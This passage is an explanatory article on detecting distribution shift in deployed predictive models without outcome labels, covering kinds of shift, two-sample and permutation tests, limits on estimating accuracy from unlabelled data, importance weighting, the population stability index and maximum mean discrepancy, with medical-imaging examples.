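# Statistical detection of distribution shift without outcome labels

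## What is distribution shift, and why look for it without labels?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to validate a predictive model and that of the data the model is later applied to. Patients, equipment and record-keeping all change while a model is in use, so the accuracy its developers measured on older data may no longer hold. Comparing the model's predictions with the true outcomes, called labels, would test this directly, but the labels are often not yet available. Statistical methods can instead compare recent inputs, or the model's outputs for them, with older ones and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would readily produce.

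Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on the previous year's images, of which 0.1% come from patients with pneumonia, and for several months it flags about 0.1% of new patients. In one week of January, it flags 5%. The model has not changed since August, so the images must have. A winter outbreak would explain the jump, in which case the true rate may be higher than 5%, because a model trained on a year of rare pneumonia tends to classify doubtful cases as healthy. A new scanner whose images resemble those of sick patients would also explain it, but then most of the flagged patients would be healthy. Without confirmed diagnoses, the hospital cannot tell which explanation is correct.

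### Why the outcomes are missing

Some diagnoses take months. Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021), in *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, examined the records of 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds whose family doctors had requested a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The median wait for the diagnosis was 43 days when the first X-ray was positive and 204 days when it was negative, as it was for 17.7% of the patients. Human readers made those errors, but a model's misses would be discovered just as slowly. Because the delay is longest for the cases that the reader got wrong, the labels that arrive first overstate any reader's accuracy. The true delays are probably longer, since the study left out X-rays from more than a year before diagnosis.

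Other outcomes need an expert's judgement, and paying annotators for a steady supply of labels can cost too much, as Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Software that extracts labels from clinical notes is cheaper, but a shift can make its labels less accurate. For example, clinicians write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in the number of such patients might lead to more labelling errors.

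Some labels would never come. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a workflow in which software alone reports the X-rays it classifies as normal. UK rules currently forbid this, because a human operator must sign every report. If the rules changed, radiologists would stop reading those images, and the usual audits of discrepancies between readers would stop too. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could still report a random selection, which would recover some labels but take up some of the expert time the software was meant to save. Such planning is rare. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had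 a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, here an X-ray, and y for its outcome, here 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and outcome in the reference sample, the data from the period or setting in which the model was validated. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

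p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y | x) is the probability of pneumonia given the image. In the other factorisation, p(y) is the prevalence of pneumonia, and p(x | y) is the distribution of images among people with and without the disease. A shift means that the distribution in deployment, q(x, y), differs from p(x, y). The named kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

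**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but leaves p(y | x) unchanged. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) create it by changing the share of chest X-rays from each of two scanners, or the share from women. Covariate shift assumes that p(y | x) stays fixed, and Dolin and colleagues point out that practitioners typically cannot verify this without a separate test.

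**Label shift** changes p(y) but not p(x | y). In the winter outbreak, for example, more people have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Suppose a hazy patch appears on the images of 80% of people with pneumonia and 5% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a person with the patch has a 1.6% chance of having pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and a 46% chance when it is 5%. A model that still uses the August prevalence of 0.1% will give probabilities that are far too low. The share of images with the patch also rises from about 5% to nearly 9%, so label shift changes the distribution of the inputs too.

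**Concept shift** changes p(y | x). As the patch shows, label shift does too, so writers usually reserve the term for changes in the relation between image and outcome that a new prevalence cannot explain. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists new diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions as causes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add that hospitals in the same project may follow different annotation policies or grading scales. Nash and colleagues report that radiology has no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, which leaves these images open to concept shift. If a hospital begins to count stable chronic changes as normal, identical images get different outcomes, and comparing the images alone cannot reveal the change.

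Real changes rarely affect only one factor. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict deaths in a US hospital from records that include diagnosis codes. They found both covariate and concept shift, along with worse predictions, when the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes. The right repair depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a new scanner and a change in prevalence can affect a model's outputs in similar ways, and that correcting for prevalence may do serious harm when the scanner is the cause.

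### Model outputs and performance measures

A neural network turns an X-ray into a prediction in stages, none of which requires knowing y, and a detector can use the numbers from any stage. The earlier layers convert the pixels into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the image. The last layer converts the embedding into logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into predicted probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.

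Measuring performance requires the outcome y. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that always predicts "no pneumonia" is 99.9% accurate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.81 if not.

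The same shift can affect one of these measures and not another. The AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, and pure label shift does not change those distributions. The outbreak would therefore leave the AUC unchanged but make the predicted probabilities less accurate, which would worsen the Brier score.

### How a two-sample test works

Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so a detector needs a rule for how much difference to tolerate. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) takes this rule from statistical two-sample testing. The test compares a reference sample with a deployment window, which is a batch of recent unlabelled inputs. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution, p(x) = q(x). A test statistic measures the difference between them as a single number, such as the gap between the model's average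 predicted probabilities on the two samples.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. The user chooses a significance level α in advance, often 0.05, and the detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. Sensitivity, or statistical power, is the share of shifts of a given kind that the detector flags. It increases with the size of the shift and the number of inputs. It also depends on the statistic. For example, a comparison of averages will rarely flag a shift that leaves the average unchanged.

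A permutation test computes a p-value by reshuffling the data. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher's randomised experiments, nearly a century ago. Suppose three reference X-rays have predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three from the window have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The averages differ by 0.53. There are 20 ways to split the six pooled numbers into two groups of three, and the difference reaches 0.53 in only two of them, the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. It can't be lower with samples this small, so at α = 0.05 the test would miss even the largest shift.

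Real samples allow too many splits to list. Software therefore draws M reshuffles at random, counts the number b whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, and computes

p-value = (1 + b) / (1 + M)

If 12 of 999 reshuffles match or exceed the observed statistic, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The added ones count the actual arrangement, which is itself one of the possible splits. Many programs leave them out, according to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016). This makes their p-values too small by about 1/M, where M is the number of reshuffles, and sometimes exactly zero, which is impossible when every possible split is counted.

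The method works because, under the null hypothesis, the tags "reference" and "window" carry no information about where an image came from. Every way of assigning the tags is then equally likely, as *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) explains. Apart from ties, the observed statistic is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the reshuffled ones, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The method needs no formula for the distribution of X-rays, but the images must be interchangeable. In the mammography data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, each examination contains four images of one patient, so they reshuffled whole examinations to avoid the excess false alarms that splitting them up would have produced.

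*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even trained people misread the results of statistical tests, with the same errors appearing among students, researchers and professionals. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains the errors that matter most for monitoring. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the data have a 1% chance of being unshifted. A p-value of 0.40 does not show that nothing has changed, since a test on a small window can miss a large shift. A tiny p-value does not mean that a difference is important, because very minor differences become statistically significant in a large sample.

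### Unusual inputs, shifted windows and lost performance

With a single input there is no second sample to test, so deciding whether one X-ray is unusual becomes what Rabanser and colleagues call anomaly detection. Whether an input is unusual is a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane. Conversely, an ordinary image may be hard to classify, though a model can be uncertain about an image and still label it correctly.

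A window of images can differ from the reference sample even when every image in it is ordinary. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) gives the example of a model for retinal photographs whose developers validated it on a mixed population, but which a clinic then uses mainly on one group. Each photograph resembles some photograph in the reference sample, and only the proportions have changed, so a method that checks images one at a time will not detect the shift. Such a change can matter a good deal because a model may perform better on some groups than on others. In the paper's data, the model correctly identified between 50% and 79% of patients with referable eye disease, depending on their ethnic group.

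Dolin and colleagues use a separate hypothesis test for whether the model now makes more errors. Let M₀ be the model's performance on the reference distribution, M₁ its performance in deployment, and τ the largest drop that users will tolerate. The null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ. If a hospital sets τ at 0.03 for the AUC, a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 is acceptable and a fall to 0.85 is not. Measuring M₁ directly requires labels. A two-sample test on unlabelled data checks only whether the distributions are equal, and the central difficulty of the field is determining how much one can infer about errors from the result.

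Because a distribution can change without performance getting worse, there are two kinds of unwanted alarm. A false alarm occurs when the distribution has not changed and the statistic crosses the threshold by chance. A benign alarm occurs when the shift is real but does not worsen the chosen performance measure by more than the tolerated amount. A shift that does worsen it by more than that amount is called a harmful shift.

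Kore and colleagues give an example from 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital system in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined image data with model outputs flagged the first wave, with some delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings it predicts, hardly changed. By that measure the shift was benign, but the alarm was not false, since a new disease had appeared in the images. A different measure might have led to a different conclusion. When they changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. Whether a shift is benign therefore depends on the performance measure and how much change is tolerable, as well as on the data.

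The significance level α limits false alarms but not benign ones. Koch and colleagues found that the false-alarm rates of all three of their tests stayed close to the chosen α. A hospital that runs one test a week at α = 0.05 should still expect two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed, though stricter rules for repeated testing can reduce that number. Benign alarms become more common as the window grows, because a larger window makes a test more sensitive to every real difference, including trivial ones. The false-alarm rate stays at α, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% can still raise mostly alarms that call for no repair.

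## Can unlabelled data show that a model has become less accurate?

Unlabelled data can show that a model has become less accurate only when combined with an assumption about how the outcomes have changed. The data reveal q(x), the distribution of the new inputs, but accuracy also depends on q(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the input. If only q(y | x) changes, a model can fail badly while everything a detector can measure without labels stays the same.

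### A loss of accuracy that leaves the inputs unchanged

Suppose a model's inputs fall equally into groups A and B, and the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome correctly 90% of the time in each. The outcomes in group B then flip, so inputs that used to go with "yes" now go with "no", and vice versa. The model is now right only 10% of the time in group B, and its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. The inputs have not changed, and neither have the predictions, because the model computes them from the inputs alone. A less extreme change is just as hard to see. If a random quarter of the outcomes in group B flip, overall accuracy falls to 80% and the inputs still do not change.

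A more sensitive detector would not help, because embeddings, logits, confidence scores and disagreements between models are all functions of the input x. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the general argument that if the distribution of x stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from x. As this implies, pure concept shift produced exactly zero change in every metric in the paper's tests.

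In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a shift detector on ten datasets. The detector retrains part of a model to contradict the model's original predictions on new inputs, then measures how much this interferes with the model's performance on labelled reference cases. To create a concept shift, they swapped the class labels of the new cases without changing the inputs, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, the detector's AUC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, the detector responded to a slight change in the inputs caused by the way they drew the batches. When they changed the class frequencies instead, the model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but the detector's AUC was 0.92 or higher on seven datasets.

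Labelling 20 cases can reveal the loss of accuracy caused by the flip in group B, which even a million unlabelled inputs cannot reveal. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 has about a 0.2% chance of getting 13 or fewer of 20 randomly chosen cases right. At an accuracy of 0.50, the chance is 94%.

### When the data determine accuracy

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who knows the reference distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution q(x) exactly, as if from infinite samples. Accuracy on the new data is identifiable if this knowledge, plus any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible value for it. They prove that, without assumptions on the classifier, accuracy is identifiable if and only if the same knowledge and assumptions leave only one possible q(y | x).

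One direction of the proof assumes that only one q(y | x) is possible. The analyst then knows the whole distribution of the new data and can calculate any classifier's accuracy. The other direction assumes that two candidates for q(y | x) remain. For some kind of X-ray, the probability of pneumonia might be 0.8 under the first candidate and 0.3 under the second. An analyst can construct a classifier that predicts "no pneumonia" wherever the probability of pneumonia is higher under the first candidate, and "pneumonia" wherever it is lower. On these X-rays, the classifier is wrong 80% of the time if the first candidate is true and 30% of the time if the second is. It makes more errors under the first candidate wherever the two differ, so the differences cannot cancel out, and its overall accuracy depends on which candidate is true. The data fit both candidates equally well, so they cannot determine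 that accuracy.

The proof relies on a classifier built for the purpose, and a particular model may be easier to assess. For example, a model that predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence, so a reliable figure for the prevalence would be enough to calculate its accuracy, even if nobody knew which patients were ill. Useful models do not have such simple errors. For classifiers in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier, because anyone who knew q(y | x) could build that classifier by predicting the most likely outcome for each input.

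No method of estimating accuracy therefore works under every kind of shift. Two shifts can produce the same unlabelled data but leave the model with different accuracies, and a method would return the same estimate for both. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit also applies to the confidence-based estimator they propose in the same paper.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not remove the ambiguity. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a similar result for models that return a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. Within every class, the set should include the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Two versions of the new data can have identical inputs but need different sets, so a method that meets the target for both without labels must return needlessly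 large sets for one of them. Labels solve the problem, but with two classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled cases from each class before it can exclude any outcome.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

The covariate shift assumption, q(y | x) = p(y | x), supplies the missing information. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.95 in one group of patients and 0.70 in another. In the reference sample, 90% of patients belong to the first group, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. If the mix changes to 50/50 and accuracy within each group stays the same, we can calculate without new labels that overall accuracy falls to 0.825.

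Importance weighting extends the calculation to inputs that do not fall into a few neat groups. Each labelled reference case gets a weight equal to the factor by which inputs like it have become more or less common:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The estimated error rate on the new data is the sum of the weights of the reference cases the model got wrong, divided by the total number of reference cases. In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the first group and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the second. A reference sample of 1,000 patients would contain about 45 errors among the 900 patients in the first group and 30 among the 100 in the second. The weights of these errors add up to 45 × 0.56 + 30 × 5 ≈ 175, so the estimated error rate is 17.5% and the accuracy is again 0.825.

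Large weights always make an estimate less precise, and this one gives large weights to the 100 patients in the smaller group. Its standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the accuracy on the reference sample.

With many variables, the analyst must also estimate the weights. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) models the odds that a person with given characteristics belongs to the reference population rather than the new one, and uses the inverse of those odds as the weight. The method works even when the prediction model describes the outcome poorly. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) adds a second model that predicts the size of the error from a person's characteristics. Combining this model with the weights gives a "doubly robust" estimator, which remains valid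 in large samples if either the weights or the error model is correct.

Neither method can assess inputs that never occurred in the reference data, because p(x) is zero for those inputs, the weight is undefined and there are no labelled cases to count. Suppose half of the new patients come from a third group that is absent from the reference sample, and the other half come from the group with an accuracy of 0.95. Overall accuracy could then be anything from 0.475 to 0.975.

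*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift guarantees little about a classifier's accuracy when the reference and new inputs do not overlap. The paper studies how to train a classifier for a new setting using labelled data from an old one and unlabelled data from the new one. In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The reference data contain only the odd-numbered points, all with outcome 0, and the new data contain only the even-numbered points, all with outcome 1. The two sets of inputs look almost alike over any stretch of the line. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both sets, so no point has changed its outcome. Yet a classifier that always predicts 0 is right on all the reference data and wrong on all the new data.

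Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would demonstrate the same thing if every missing point had a tiny probability, which would restore the overlap. They also point out that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so any pattern of new outcomes is consistent with covariate shift. This is normal for X-rays, since no two images are identical. In practice, importance weighting therefore also relies on similar images having similar outcome probabilities.

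Their theorems use the same device as the later proof by Garg and colleagues. Two rules for assigning outcomes agree on every reference input and disagree on every new one. Any classifier's error rates on the new inputs under the two rules add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. The theorems show that covariate shift combined with only one of two other conditions does not guarantee success. The first condition is that the two input distributions are close, as measured by a distance suited to the type of classifier. The second is that some classifier of that type does well on both the old and the new data. Earlier work had shown that these two conditions together are sufficient, even without covariate shift. But unlabelled data cannot confirm the second condition, because it depends on the new outcomes.

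### When the kind of shift is unknown

Accuracy is also identifiable under label shift, provided that the classes differ enough in their inputs. An analyst can estimate the new class frequencies from the model's own predictions, then estimate accuracy by weighting each reference case by q(y)/p(y), the ratio of its class's new frequency to its reference frequency. But the analyst has to know whether the shift is covariate shift or label shift, because the two assumptions can give different estimates of accuracy from the same data.

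In the earlier X-ray example, a hazy patch appears on the images of 80% of people with pneumonia and 5% of people without it. Among the reference patients, 10% have pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia whenever it finds the patch, which makes its accuracy 0.935. The share of images with the patch then rises from 12.5% to 42.5%, and two explanations fit the new images perfectly. Under label shift, half of the new patients have pneumonia, and the model's accuracy is 0.875. Under covariate shift, 64% of patients with the patch have pneumonia, as in the reference data, so only 29% of the new patients have pneumonia and the accuracy is 0.834.

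Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This claim is too strong and comes from a sign error in their derivation. The error rates are equal if the classes are equally common in the reference data and the classifier divides the inputs midway between the curves. The mistake doesn't affect the corollary, which requires only one case in which the rates differ.

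Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, concludes that data without new labels cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. But such data can sometimes rule out label shift. In the example, label shift alone could not produce a patch on 90% of images, because only 80% of people with pneumonia have one. Unlabelled data can never rule out covariate shift, because it is compatible with any new mix of inputs already seen.

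Tasche examines a broader assumption, factorizable joint shift, which includes covariate shift and label shift as special cases. Under this assumption, each case's weight is the product of a factor for its input and a factor for its outcome. The assumption is too broad for the shift to be identified from unlabelled data without further constraints. Assuming that some relation between inputs and outcomes stays stable is not enough either. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) shows this with two features that both predict the outcome in the reference data. If only one of them will continue to predict it, no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which.

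Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a narrower assumption, sparse joint shift. The outcome and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given those few and the outcome, must stay the same. For example, customers might become more likely to leave a company in some states and less likely in others, while those who leave in each state otherwise look the same as before. Their method, SEES, reweights the reference inputs to match the new ones, using weights that depend only on the outcome and a few features. It then applies these weights to the model's known errors to estimate its accuracy on the new data. The shift can be identified if the remaining features differ enough between outcomes to reveal how the outcomes have changed.

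Chen and colleagues tested SEES on a model that predicts COVID-19 test results. In the reference data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the new data, they raised the rate to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a fall of 16.7 points, while a method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. This simulation favours SEES because they designed the shift to satisfy its assumption. Comparisons between US states and between years are a harder test because those shifts occurred naturally. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of each method's estimate of the change in accuracy.

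| Prediction task | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version had the smallest error on all three tasks, while the discrete version did slightly worse than the label-shift method on insurance. SEES is more flexible, but it was a little less accurate under pure label shift than the method designed for that shift, and its errors often grew as more features shifted. As Tasche points out, sparse joint shift covers only those covariate shifts that are confined to a few features. It also excludes the flip in group B, where "yes" cases now look the way "no" cases used to. SEES would detect no change in the inputs, give every case a weight of 1 and estimate that the model was still 90%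 accurate.

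## How do statistical tests compare old and new inputs?

The simplest tests compare old and new inputs one feature at a time. Others compare whole inputs, so they can also detect changes in how features occur together. But their sensitivity depends heavily on how they measure similarity and which numbers represent each input.

### One feature at a time

For a numerical feature such as age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares cumulative shares. Let F_p(z) be the share of reference patients aged z or younger, and F_q(z) the same share in the deployment window. The statistic is the largest gap between them at any age:

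D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose 40% of reference patients and 55% of new patients are 60 or younger, and no other age gives a wider gap, so D is 0.15. With 200 patients in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm at α = 0.05. With 100 in each, the threshold is about 0.19, and the same gap raises no alarm. Because the test uses only the order of the values, these thresholds hold for any continuous feature, whatever the shape of its distribution.

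Some categories have no natural order, such as the scanner that took an image. The chi-squared test compares the observed count O in each cell of a table with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same shares:

X² = sum of (O − E)² / E over all cells

If one of two scanners took 600 of 1,000 reference images and 550 of 1,000 new ones, the expected count for that scanner is 575 in each sample. The chi-squared statistic is 5.1 and the p-value is 0.02. The same percentages in samples of 100 give a statistic of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.47.

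In very large samples, both tests flag differences too small to matter in practice. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample, and calculate a Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value of 0.15%. That figure treats the original 50% as exact. If the 50% is also estimated from a sample, the p-value is closer to 2.5%, which would still raise an alarm at α = 0.05.

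### The population stability index

A bank may have to wait a year to learn whether a customer will default on a loan. In the meantime, it can check whether its current customers resemble those on whom it built its credit model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides a feature into categories, such as income bands, and compares the reference share p_j of each category with its new share q_j:

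PSI = sum of (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j) over all categories

In the scanner example, the PSI is 0.01 whether the samples contain 100 images or 1,000, because the formula uses only the shares. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis and criticise them for ignoring sampling error in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023). *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

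A better threshold comes from statistical theory. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are exact, the sample size times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories. For ten categories and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.34 with 50 customers, 0.034 with 500 and 0.0017 with 10,000. A fixed cut-off of 0.25 is therefore too low for small samples. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 customers in ten equally common categories without any shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of runs.

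They also object that the PSI almost never reached 0.25 when they simulated a moderate shift with 500 customers. This objection is weaker because the true PSI of that shift was 0.1, so an accurate estimate should stay well below 0.25, and the customary response would only be to investigate. They propose instead to test whether any category's share has moved by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points, with a threshold that depends on the sample size. This avoids alarms about trivial changes in large samples, but the tolerance applies to the inputs, not to the model's accuracy.

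*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients diagnosed in different years. With more than 240,000 cases a year, chi-squared tests were significant for most comparisons, although the differences were small by a standard measure of effect size. The paper reports moderate to significant differences in the population stability index (PSI) between 2000 and recent years, with a maximum of 2.96. But the calculation used percentages instead of proportions, which makes every value 100 times too large. The correct maximum is about 0.03, so all the comparisons fall below the lower cut-off of 0.1. Even so, the share of patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.6% to 16.5% between 2000 and 2016, which could matter for a model whose performance varies with age.

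The result also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the PSI becomes infinite if a category occurs in only one of the two samples.

### Many features and their combinations

Testing many features separately makes a false alarm likely unless each test uses a stricter threshold. With 100 independent features, no shift, and a threshold of α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, K, so only a p-value at or below α/K triggers an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α, whether or not the features are independent.

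Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. Real differences can still produce p-values below it. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in MNIST's training set with those in its test set and found a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training sixes lean slightly to the right. The correction reduces sensitivity, especially when many features are nearly identical, because the tests then repeat almost the same comparison at a much stricter threshold. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that corrected single-feature tests performed about as well as a test on all features together.

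Tests that check one feature at a time miss any shift that changes only how features combine. Suppose a hospital takes half of its X-rays on scanner A, with patients lying down, and half on scanner B, with patients standing. It then swaps the scanners, so patients lie down for scanner B and stand for scanner A. Each scanner still produces half of the images, and half of the patients still lie down, so a test on either feature alone shows no change. Yet every new image combines a scanner and a position that never occurred together in the reference sample.

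A chi-squared test on the four combinations would detect this swap easily. But 20 two-valued features have more than a million combinations, far too many to count reliably in an ordinary window.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs without counting combinations. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, build it from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

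k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / γ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

The kernel makes it possible to describe a whole distribution by a single function. For any point t, average its similarity to inputs from the reference distribution:

μ_p(t) = E[k(x, t)], with x drawn from p

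This function, the mean embedding of p, is high where reference inputs are common and low where they are rare. It differs from the embedding that a neural network computes for one input. The deployment distribution has its own mean embedding, μ_q, and the MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings.

To calculate that distance, treat each input as a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals k(x, x′). The mean embedding is the average of these vectors. Expanding the squared distance between two averages works like (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and only similarities remain:

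MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

The inputs x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and y and y′ are independent draws from the deployment distribution. MMD² is therefore the average similarity within the old inputs, plus the average similarity within the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. Some kernels lack this property. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails.

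With m reference inputs and n deployment inputs, averages over pairs replace the expectations:

estimated MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(x_i, y_j)

The first two sums leave out pairs where i = j, because an input's similarity to itself is always 1 and would inflate the result. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average, though it can be negative when the samples are alike.

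If the bandwidth γ is far too small or far too large, the test cannot distinguish near pairs from distant ones, because almost all pairs have a similarity near 0 or near 1, respectively. A common rule sets γ to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled sample. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that no theory explains when this rule works well. The median was the best choice in one of their simulations, but larger bandwidths did better in another.

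### A worked example

Suppose four reference images have brightness values of 9, 10, 10 and 11. A fault then makes some images too dark and others too bright, so four new images have values of 0, 1, 19 and 20. Both samples have an average of 10. The eight values form 28 pairs with a median distance of 9, so γ = 9. Two images that differ by 1 have a similarity of exp(−1/81) = 0.99, and two that differ by 10 have a similarity of exp(−100/81) = 0.29.

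The average similarity is 0.984 for the six pairs of reference images, 0.337 for the six pairs of new images and 0.332 for the 16 mixed pairs. This gives

MMD² = 0.984 + 0.337 − 2 × 0.332 = 0.657

There are 70 ways to split the eight values into two groups of four. Only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.657, and the next highest result is 0.36. The permutation p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which is the smallest possible with four values in each sample. This is below α = 0.05, so the test raises an alarm.

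Other tests would miss this fault. The averages are equal, so a test that compares them would find no difference. In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov permutation test, the largest gap between the cumulative shares is 0.5, but 46 of the 70 splits produce a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.66.

### Least-squares density difference

Another approach is to estimate the squared difference between the two probability densities, added up over all possible inputs:

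L² = ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx

The obvious method is to estimate each density and subtract, but each estimate has its own errors. Least-squares density difference estimates p − q directly. It models the difference as a function g, a weighted sum of bell curves centred on b of the inputs, and chooses the weights that minimise the squared error:

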